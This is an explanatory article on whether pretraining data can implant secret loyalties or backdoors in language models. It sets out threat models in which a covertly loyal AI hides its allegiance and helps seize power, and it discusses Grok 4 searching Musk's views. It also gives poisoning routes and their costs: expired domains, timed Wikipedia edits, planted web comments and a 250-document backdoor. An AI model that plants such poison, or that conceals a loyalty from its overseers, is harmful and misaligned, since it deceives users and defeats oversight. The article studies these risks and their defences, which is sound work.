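# Implanting allegiances in AI models through pretraining data

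## What would it mean for a model to hold an allegiance in its base weights?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, most of which its developer collects from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, and the developer decides which parts to use. Security researchers have therefore begun to ask whether somebody could use that text to make a model favour a particular government, company or person. An allegiance, or loyalty, is a disposition to favour the interests of one party, called the principal, across many situations.

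A model's weights are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. They contain no readable list of opinions, so saying that a model holds an allegiance in its weights means that training has caused it to favour the principal in a range of situations, without instructions in its prompt to do so. If the allegiance is in the *base* weights, the model acquired it during pretraining, the first stage of training.

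### The stages of training

That first stage is pretraining. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model assign a probability to every token that might come next. Training then nudges the weights so that the token which did come next would have received a higher probability. Over a text of T tokens, it reduces this quantity, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

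Here θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and p_θ for the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. A token that the model assigned a probability of 1% adds about 4.6 to the sum, while one it assigned 90% adds about 0.1. The formula doesn't account for whether a text is true or who wrote it, so a token from a ministry's press release counts as much as one from an encyclopedia unless the developer has filtered or reweighted the corpus.

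Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and becomes an assistant only through later training. It will continue a government communiqué in the government's voice and a dissident's letter in the dissident's. "Allegiance" is an awkward word for a base model because the model can write for any side with enough text in the pretraining data. The word is still useful in two cases. A base model might favor one side in contexts that call for neither, or an assistant trained from it might inherit a bias towards one side. The inherited bias matters more in practice, because hardly anyone outside research uses a base model directly.

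All later training is called post-training. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts with good answers, using the same loss as in pretraining. Next is preference training, in which graders compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict the graders' choices and scores the first model's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the graders' choices without this second model. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, rewarding the model for, say, writing a program that passes its tests. Safety training is part of post-training and can use any of these methods.

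Pretraining and post-training differ in who can influence the data. Anyone who publishes a web page has a chance of getting text into a pretraining corpus, as *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out in its survey of how attackers might tamper with models. But outsiders have little control over what happens to their text. They cannot know whether it will pass the developer's filters, be selected for training, or teach the model what they intended. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so an attacker generally needs help from an insider. The exception is user feedback. If a developer trains on users' ratings, a coordinated group of users can push the model in a direction they like. Insiders can also reach the pretraining corpus, and the developer itself shapes that corpus by deciding what to include.

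### Five things that text might plant

Suppose a small country, Kestria, has a border dispute with its neighbour Dolmark, and Kestria's government wants the world's AI models to take its side. Pretraining text could conceivably help it in five different ways, but evidence that text can help in one of these ways is not evidence that it can help in the others.

The most modest possibility is that the model holds a false belief. Suppose Kestria fired the first shot in its border war with Dolmark, but thousands of pages in the training data blame Dolmark, and the model repeats the error whenever a user asks who started the war. This benefits Kestria, but the model need not favour Kestria on any other question, and an honest mistake in the training data would have had the same effect.

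A slant affects how a model treats a whole subject, and every sentence the model writes may still be true. The model calls Kestria's emergency laws "security measures" and Dolmark's "repression". It mentions Dolmark's political prisoners without being asked, but Kestria's only on request. A corpus with ten times as much Kestrian text as Dolmarkian might produce this slant by accident. Real slants are also less consistent than this example. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) audited four leading models and found that the Chinese model DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

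A preference between two named parties appears when the model has to choose between them. A purchasing manager pastes in two bids that differ only in the supplier's country, and the model recommends the Kestrian firm. When the manager swaps the country names, the model recommends the other bid, which is now the Kestrian one. This preference may affect decisions even in a model that describes both countries even-handedly.

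A model with a triggered behaviour, or backdoor, treats the two countries alike until a particular word or situation appears in its input. It then does one thing that the attacker chose in advance, such as inserting a security flaw into the code it is writing. Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors more worrying than ideological bias because a backdoor can stay inactive through every test, while evaluators can find a constant bias by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics.

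In the most ambitious case, the model decides for itself how to serve Kestria, and Kestria's agents don't specify any of its particular acts. While drafting a treaty for a third country, it words a clause on river rights loosely, in a way that will suit Kestria later. While reviewing the website of a Kestrian opposition newspaper, it finds a weakness and leaves it out of the report. On most days it does nothing unusual, because Kestria has nothing at stake or the risk of discovery looks too high.

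In *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, Kwon explains that an attacker who implants a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the act during training, while one who implants a loyalty fixes only the goal and leaves the model to choose the act. The model must then represent who the principal is and what it wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of getting caught and decide what to do. Kwon expects this to take more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, for which 250 documents were enough in one experiment.

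A commenter on the post disagreed strongly. The commenter argued that a frontier model already knows in detail what any well-known government wants and how a covert sympathiser would behave, and that its training text is full of advertisers, influencers and propagandists who hide their interest. A small amount of training might then be enough to attach that pattern to a chosen principal. Kwon agreed about the knowledge but kept the conclusion, because a model can know how a Kestrian agent would act without being disposed to act as one, unprompted, in situations far from anything in the planted text. An invented country is a slightly misleading example, since the model would already know a great deal about a real principal. Both agreed that the way to find out how much harder it is to instil a loyalty is to run the training.

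### Secret loyalty and its two dimensions

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The research organisation Forethought, summarising the paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally, which rules out a slant produced accidentally by a lopsided corpus. The secrecy condition excludes overt loyalties, such as a rule in a developer's published specification that its model should put the developer first. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with these because people can see them.

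A planted, undisclosed preference for Kestrian suppliers would meet the definition, even if the model did no scheming. To separate such narrow cases from the alarming ones, the paper uses two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to a model that continuously assesses its situation. Action-space breadth ranges from one predetermined act to any act that the model judges useful. Kwon and colleagues designed these dimensions only for secret loyalties, so applying them to a mere false belief stretches them a little, but the comparison is useful.

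| What the text plants | When it shows (activation) | What the model does (action space) |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | When the disputed fact comes up | Repeats one claim |
| Slant | Across a whole subject | Tilts wording and selection |
| Preference | When the two parties compete | Picks one of the options on offer |
| Triggered behaviour | Only when the trigger appears | Performs one act fixed in advance |
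| Loyalty by own judgement | Whenever the model judges the moment right | Whatever it judges useful to the principal |

A backdoor activates far more narrowly than a slant but can do far more damage. In a mixed case, a model might wait for a password and then use its full judgement on Kestria's behalf. The table's distinctions matter when reading claims that secret loyalties already exist. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models and that these evade auditors who see only the model's answers. These loyalties were narrow, and the researchers installed them by fine-tuning finished models, so we can learn little about pretraining from them.

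### Why researchers connect loyalty with coups

People who write about secret loyalties worry more about seizures of power than about public opinion. Anyone who wants to take over a state unlawfully has always needed many others to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. In a passage from its constitution for its Claude models, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even at Anthropic's own request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A secretly loyal model would remove that check, because it could do the work of many officials, engineers and soldiers without refusing the party it was loyal to.

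Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Davidson, 2026) describes a threat model in which an attacker poisons training data and the resulting systems help the attacker seize power. In the worst scenarios, the loyal model does AI research and tampers with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee sets three conditions for harm on that scale. The training must produce the loyalty the principal intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have both the ability and the position to act on it. The first condition could fail through misgeneralisation. For example, Kestria might train for a subtle tilt on border questions and get a model that praises authoritarian governments everywhere, which would expose the loyalty. Banerjee sees little evidence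 so far that misgeneralisation will be a serious obstacle, and regards concealment as the least certain of the three conditions. Banerjee and Aarne judged in mid-2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for a principal but might acquire them soon.

The coup argument is weaker for pretraining than it first appears. Banerjee most fears company executives and states with people inside the company, and neither has to rely on planting web pages. He also thinks an attack is most likely to succeed at the end of training, when little remains that could wear the loyalty away, whereas pretraining comes at the start. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoning pretraining data can instil a sophisticated loyalty at all, since the method may be too indirect for such a precise change.

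### The boundary case: Grok and Elon Musk

In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, and within days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. The model's visible reasoning included a search of Musk's posts on the social network X and a remark that his stance could provide context. It answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison instead asked whom "one" should support, the model gave a long comparison of both cases. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion and US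 immigration among the other subjects that prompted it to look up Musk's views. A question about the best type of mango did not prompt such a search.

This looks a good deal like loyalty. The behavior had an identifiable beneficiary and appeared across unrelated political subjects, and xAI had not announced it. In Kwon and colleagues' terms, the activation was fairly broad, but the action was narrow because the model looked up a view and conformed to it. They cite the case among their reasons for taking the threat seriously.

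Grok's behavior seems to have been unintended. Willison obtained the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and found no mention of Musk. It did include an instruction to look for sources representing all parties. He guessed that Grok "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked to them for an opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. According to The Decoder, xAI said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The behavior was also poorly concealed, since anyone who opened the model's reasoning could see its searches.

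If that explanation is right, nobody had to plant text in Musk's favour, because the prompt told the model who had built it and the fact that Musk owns xAI appears all over the web. But the explanation rests on the model's displayed reasoning and the word of an interested company, and xAI had at that point published no technical documentation that would let outsiders check what training had contributed. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a software vendor's own test, found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it covered, which is some evidence against reading the habit as devotion to Musk's interests.

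xAI promised a fix to the model itself, but what it changed first was the prompt. It added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis and, as Willison recorded, another telling the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity. The prompt can also create a tilt. The New York Times compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time and found, as The Decoder reports, that edits to the instructions had moved the version on X to the right, often after feedback from Musk, while a business version without those edits answered more neutrally. A tilt of that kind disappears with the instructions that cause it. One in the base weights would still be there under a new prompt, even if the prompt kept it from showing.

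## How does text published on the web reach a pretraining corpus?

Suppose Kestria's foreign ministry publishes an article that blames Dolmark for the war. Before a model can learn from it, a crawler has to visit the page, another program has to separate the article from the code around it, and the text has to pass several rounds of filtering, which remove most web pages. AI companies rarely publish the details of this process for their leading models. One of the fullest public accounts is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data and code along with its models. It describes how the institute assembled Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for its Olmo 3 models, and reports how many documents remained after each step.

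### From web page to corpus

Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and lets anyone download the copies. Ettinger and colleagues began with 104 of these crawls, from 2013 to the end of 2024, which together contained 252.6 billion documents. The Kestrian article could be missing from them because no crawler visited the page, or because the ministry's website disallowed crawling, as many sites do. If the article was included, it might appear dozens of times, because Common Crawl returns to the same addresses.

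A saved web page contains menus, scripts and layout instructions as well as prose. An extraction program keeps what looks like content and discards the rest, so text can be lost for reasons unrelated to its quality. The choice of program also affects how well the trained model performs. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared two specialised extractors with the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, and models trained on either extractor's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on its core benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues used the faster of the two extractors.

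Simple rules then remove most of the documents. Limits on length removed 40% of the pool, rules against pages with too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22%, and rules against pages that repeat themselves removed 13%. A blocklist for spam and adult sites removed less than 1%. A language classifier also removed pages that did not appear to be in English, which would include a Kestrian-language version of the article. About 15% of the documents were left. None of these rules depends on what a page claims, so a false article in clean English passes them as easily as a true one.

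Three quarters of the remaining documents were duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, the developers broke each document into short overlapping sequences of tokens and measured how many sequences two documents shared:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A and B are the two documents' sets of sequences. J is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Nobody can calculate J for every pair among billions of documents, so the developers first used a faster approximate method called MinHash to find groups of likely matches. In each group of near-copies, they kept only the version that Common Crawl had saved most recently. They then removed long passages that recurred across different documents, such as standard headers and footers.

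Deduplication greatly affects propaganda, which often consists of one article published on many sites. If Kestria reprints its article on 500 websites, deduplication will remove most of the copies. Some near-copies may remain, because the developers split the corpus into 32 parts and compared documents only within each part. The pipeline behind an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, deduplicated in 100 separate parts, according to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025).

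The last step decides how often the model will see each document. One classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics and another scored their quality, by comparing them with examples that the developers considered good and with ordinary web text. The developers discarded the bottom 40% of each topic. Above that cut, the sampling rate rose with quality according to this curve:

$$f(x)=C\,(x-a)^{p}\,e^{\lambda(x-a)}\quad\text{for } x\ge a,\qquad f(x)=0\quad\text{for } x<a$$

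Here x is a document's quality percentile within its topic and a is the cutoff, 0.4. The developers chose C, p and λ separately for each topic so that the curve yielded the right number of tokens and repeated no quality band more than seven times on average. A document just above the cutoff may hardly ever appear, while one near the top may appear seven times. They set each topic's share by training many tiny models on different mixtures and working out which mixture would do best on their benchmarks. The mixture they chose had far more science and software than the web does, and so a smaller share of everything else.

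| Step in the Dolma 3 pipeline | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages with text extracted | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and English filters | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty crawled documents reached the final mix. The text of any particular article has better odds, because when a duplicate is deleted, another copy usually remains.

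"Quality" is a misleading name for what these classifiers measure. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an earlier corpus from the same institute, states that the criteria such filters use are "inherently ideological". RefinedWeb's designers preferred fixed rules to trained classifiers, partly to reduce bias, but rules also make mistakes. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) found that a standard set of rules removed 18.1% of the tokens that a classifier had rated as high quality. Neither approach puts text from a ministry's press office, which employs professional writers, at an obvious disadvantage.

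Text can also reach a model in altered form. Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Olmo 3's pretraining ended with a phase called midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens of selected material. Less than a third of that material was ordinary web pages. It also included 5.9 billion tokens of questions and answers generated from Reddit posts and 3 billion generated from Wikipedia. A claim in a forum post might therefore appear in the corpus as an answer with no sign of who first made it.

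### Changing a dataset from outside

Earlier research on data poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that an outsider could feasibly alter web-scale datasets. They found two ways to do it and measured how much of each dataset an attacker could have altered, but they did not tamper with any data that other people would use.

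One route depends on content that changes after it is indexed. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing billions of pictures is expensive and legally risky. Each user of the dataset downloads the pictures themselves, perhaps years after the list was made. In the meantime, some website owners let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed name can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images each, for $60. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of every dataset they examined and 0.61% of the most exposed one.

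The old lists are a risk only if people still use them, so the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have corrupted. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

The other route relies on edits timed to a snapshot. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots as an alternative to crawling its live site, which it doesn't allow. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but if an article is copied before a malicious edit is removed, the edit stays in that snapshot. The process was predictable enough for an attacker to time edits this way. From 18 months of editing records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. In other languages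 the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They didn't expect anyone to achieve such rates in practice, since Wikipedia blocks abusive accounts and limits how fast people can edit.

The expired-domain route does little against a language-model corpus like Dolma 3, because Common Crawl stores the text itself, and later changes to a page don't affect the stored copy. The Wikipedia route applies, but Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply only 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool. Carlini and colleagues point out that datasets in languages other than English tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so models for smaller languages are probably more exposed.

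In response, the maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of each image's exact contents, and the researchers added an option to the most popular download tool that rejects any image whose hash has changed. This stops the attack but also rejects many harmless images that websites have only resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers therefore made the check optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

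Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots. Carlini and colleagues had proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators corrected it. By their estimate, a day's delay would let moderators catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. The paper does not report any change to the snapshots. It offers no comparable fix for Common Crawl, because the open web has no moderators and no trusted original to check against, and pages change all the time for legitimate reasons.

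The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attacks worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. Both points seem fair. The paper exposed carelessness in how datasets are distributed more than a deep flaw in machine learning, and it did not settle whether an outsider could plant text in the ordinary web pages that make up most of a corpus.

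### The odds for a planted comment

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took up that problem. Many websites let visitors post comments, and a crawler saves the comments along with the page. The researchers estimated the chance that a comment planted on a page from a typical crawl would end up in a training corpus, as a product of three probabilities:

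$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it. P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages that have comments. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them.

Researchers estimated P(captured) by replacing the real comments in saved copies of web pages with test text averaging 37.5 words, then running the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The program kept the test text in 71.9% of cases.

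For P(not filtered), they put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% survived all three. Deduplication made no difference. The whole calculation is then

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%.

Pages with their original comments survived the filters somewhat more often, at 7.2%, but Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The filters score whole documents, so a comment of a few dozen words does little to change a page's score. Repeatedly rewording the test comments didn't improve their survival much. A comment's survival seems to have depended mostly on the page it was on.

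One experiment needed 250 documents to create a simple backdoor. To get that many comments into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013), only about 6,400 of which would have comments. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If only those pages count as injectable, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03% and the number of pages rises to around 820,000. Both totals are within the range of 100,000 to one million that Graf and colleagues consider feasible.

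They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3 documents, to show that comments could reach more of the corpus than all of Wikipedia makes up. This is true of the number of documents but not of the amount of text. Of the 9.67 billion Common Crawl documents in the Dolma 3 pool, 0.13% is nearly 13 million, about twice as many as Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply. But at 37.5 words each, the planted comments would contain only about a sixth as much text as those two sources. The comparison also assumes that the attacker has posted on every page with comments, and it sets a share of pages before filtering (0.13%) against a share of documents after filtering (0.067%).

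Paid advertising failed as a way to get text into Common Crawl, although anyone can buy space on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text adverts. Most slots were empty, because advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. When the researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the adverts appeared inside sealed frames whose contents stay out of the page's text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but no advertiser had written any of it.

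Rewriting pages with a language model removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters, then had a commercial model rephrase each page in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, gibberish in 1.2%, and text designed to make a model repeat its instructions in 1.0%. When the poison was a harmful answer tied to a trigger, the content of the answer survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning and drop odd strings of characters, so rewriting protects a corpus much better against backdoors than against a plain statement that Kestria is in the right. The 0.13% figure does not account for rewriting.

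### How far to trust the estimate

Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, where they confirmed that the text survived extraction, because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites and their users. Real sites have spam filters and moderators, and a comment has to stay up until a crawler next visits. The calculation doesn't account for either of these obstacles, because the researchers inserted their text into pages that Common Crawl had already saved. The 0.13% figure is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot.

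The filtering figures look more reliable. Comment pages passed the rule-based and English filters at a combined rate of 11.6%, close to the 15% that Ettinger and colleagues report for the whole crawl. But Graf and colleagues count a page as included once it passes the quality threshold, whereas Dolma 3's developers then sampled some documents several times and others not at all.

The estimate depends on the pipeline. The English filters removed 60% of the comment pages that reached them, and a developer building a multilingual model would want to keep many of those. *Nemotron-CC* set a looser threshold for English than Dolma 3, 0.3 on the classifier's scale instead of 0.65. Stripping out comments before filtering, one of the defences Graf and colleagues suggest, would bring the estimate close to zero. The companies with the most widely used models run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't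 know which pages the crawlers visit, how often they return or what the companies discard.

The 3.4% of pages with comments may not matter much to a state. Kestria's government owns its ministries' websites and its news agency, so it can publish there as much as it likes without a moderator's approval. Its articles still have to pass extraction and filtering, and deduplication limits what it gains by reprinting them, but it can write new ones every day.

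## How many poisoned documents does it take?

Kestria's press office could write 250 articles in a few months. Whether that is enough to change a model trained on billions of documents depends on how many more poisoned documents an attacker needs as the corpus grows. Until 2025, most researchers assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of their training data in a 2024 experiment. On that assumption, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text, so an attacker has to produce more poisoned documents.

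*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption and found that it failed for a simple backdoor. The figure of 250 documents comes from this experiment, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

### The pretraining experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because earlier work on a model named Chinchilla found that it made the best use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on 12 billion. To vary the amount of clean text without changing the model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount,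 which made the smallest corpus 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a rare trigger and then hundreds of random tokens. The model was meant to learn to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. This behaviour is easy to measure in a base model. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests is much harder to study during pretraining, because a base model will continue harmful text anyway, so the backdoor shows only after refusal training.

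To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss that pretraining reduces, averaged over the text the model wrote.

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably broken.

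With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed in all of them. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter one, but the extra text did not protect it.

The word "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, but the curves Anthropic published with its own account of the study vary somewhat with model size. With 500 poisoned documents, the curves almost coincide. With 250, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and finished with an increase of about 240, against 400 or more in the others. The two largest models began to respond after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after 150 to 250, so if anything the larger models needed slightly fewer. The runs with 100 documents may have failed because they ended just short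 of the threshold.

### A fixed count against a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with 0.1% of three corpora, the first two of which are the smallest and largest in the experiment.

| Size of corpus | 0.1% of the corpus | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
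| 6 billion tokens | 6 million tokens | about 3,600 | 0.007% |
| 260 billion tokens | 260 million tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion tokens | about 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

An attacker who needs to poison a fixed percentage of the corpus must do 2,500 times as much work for the third corpus as for the first. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the work stays the same, and a bigger corpus may even help the attacker, since a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect the poisoned pages. But the experiment did not test a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which is 58 times larger than the largest one it used, so the last row only shows what would follow if the pattern continued.

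It is also unclear whether the attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents or of poisoned tokens, because all the poisoned documents in the experiment came from one recipe. The difference matters for anyone planting short texts. The comments that Graf and colleagues used averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, roughly a thirtieth the length of these documents. If the attacker needs 420,000 poisoned tokens and not just 250 documents, that means some 8,400 comments, and the number of pages to try rises from 190,000 to more than six million, far beyond what Graf and colleagues consider feasible.

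### What changes the number

Training 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, an existing model whose developers had released copies saved at many points during pretraining. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Here they could measure the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model switched language.

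The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the rate, the attack succeeded about equally often on models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples. When the poison arrived in training also made little difference. Copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps all learned the backdoor within four steps of training on only poisoned data.

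The model needed more poisoned samples in total when they made up a larger part of each batch, the set of texts a model processes before each update to its weights. In the extreme case, the four steps of pure poison, with 1,024 samples per batch, used about 4,100 poisoned samples, sixteen times the well-known figure of 250. An attacker on the open web would be unlikely to face this problem, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus will hardly ever land in the same batch.

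Souly and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted this formula to the results:

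$$\text{ASR}(\beta,n) = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, β the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset. According to the formula, the number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly with the dataset. A success rate of 80% takes about 30 in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The authors warn that many other formulas would fit equally well within the range they tested, so it would be unwise to extend this one to the size of a pretraining corpus.

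They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service to switch into German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number depended much more on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, than on the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

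Further training on clean text weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more steps without poison, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, Souly and colleagues did not try to explain the differences. Clean fine-tuning was more effective on Llama. When all the poison came at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero.

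The most effective remedy was training directly against the planted behaviour. After the researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, it almost never switched language, and about 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. This training was meant to imitate safety training, which teaches a model to refuse the harmful requests that a backdoor would make it obey. The results are a poorer guide to whether training would remove an allegiance, because a developer who doesn't suspect a preference for Kestrian suppliers has no reason to train against one.

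### Why might a count matter?

Nobody has established why the number of poisoned documents should matter more than their share of the training data. One hypothesis in the paper is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the greater amount of clean text around the poison. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models each learned the backdoor from a similar number of poisoned documents when the researchers used four times as much clean text without changing the model's size.

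Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This would explain the results with batches that held more poisoned documents, where the same amount of poison was spread over fewer updates. They leave the question to future work.

A third possibility, which these experiments did not test, is that the clean text never competed with the poison. Take a question on which the texts in a corpus disagree, and let q be the share of them that give the false answer. If a model assigns that answer a probability of p, its average loss on the question is

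$$\ell(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when p = q. Suppose 10,000 documents discuss who started the border war and 250 of them blame Dolmark. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would blame Dolmark 2.5% of the time. If the corpus grew until it held 100,000 documents on the war, with the same 250 among them, the figure would fall to 0.25%. Here the share is what counts.

A rare trigger, by contrast, appears in the poisoned documents and practically nowhere else, so q is close to 1 there whether the corpus has 6 billion or 15 trillion tokens. The model can learn to produce gibberish after the trigger without getting worse at predicting other text. This account is simplified, since real models don't reproduce frequencies exactly and also use clues such as a document's style to predict which answer will follow. But if it is roughly right, Kestria can't expect 250 documents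 to be enough for a disputed claim, even though they were enough for a nonsense trigger.

### Poison that has to compete with other text

Alber and colleagues (2025) tested false claims that other documents contradict by putting medical misinformation into a model's training data (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Nature Medicine). According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A developer relying on those benchmarks would therefore not have detected the poisoning.

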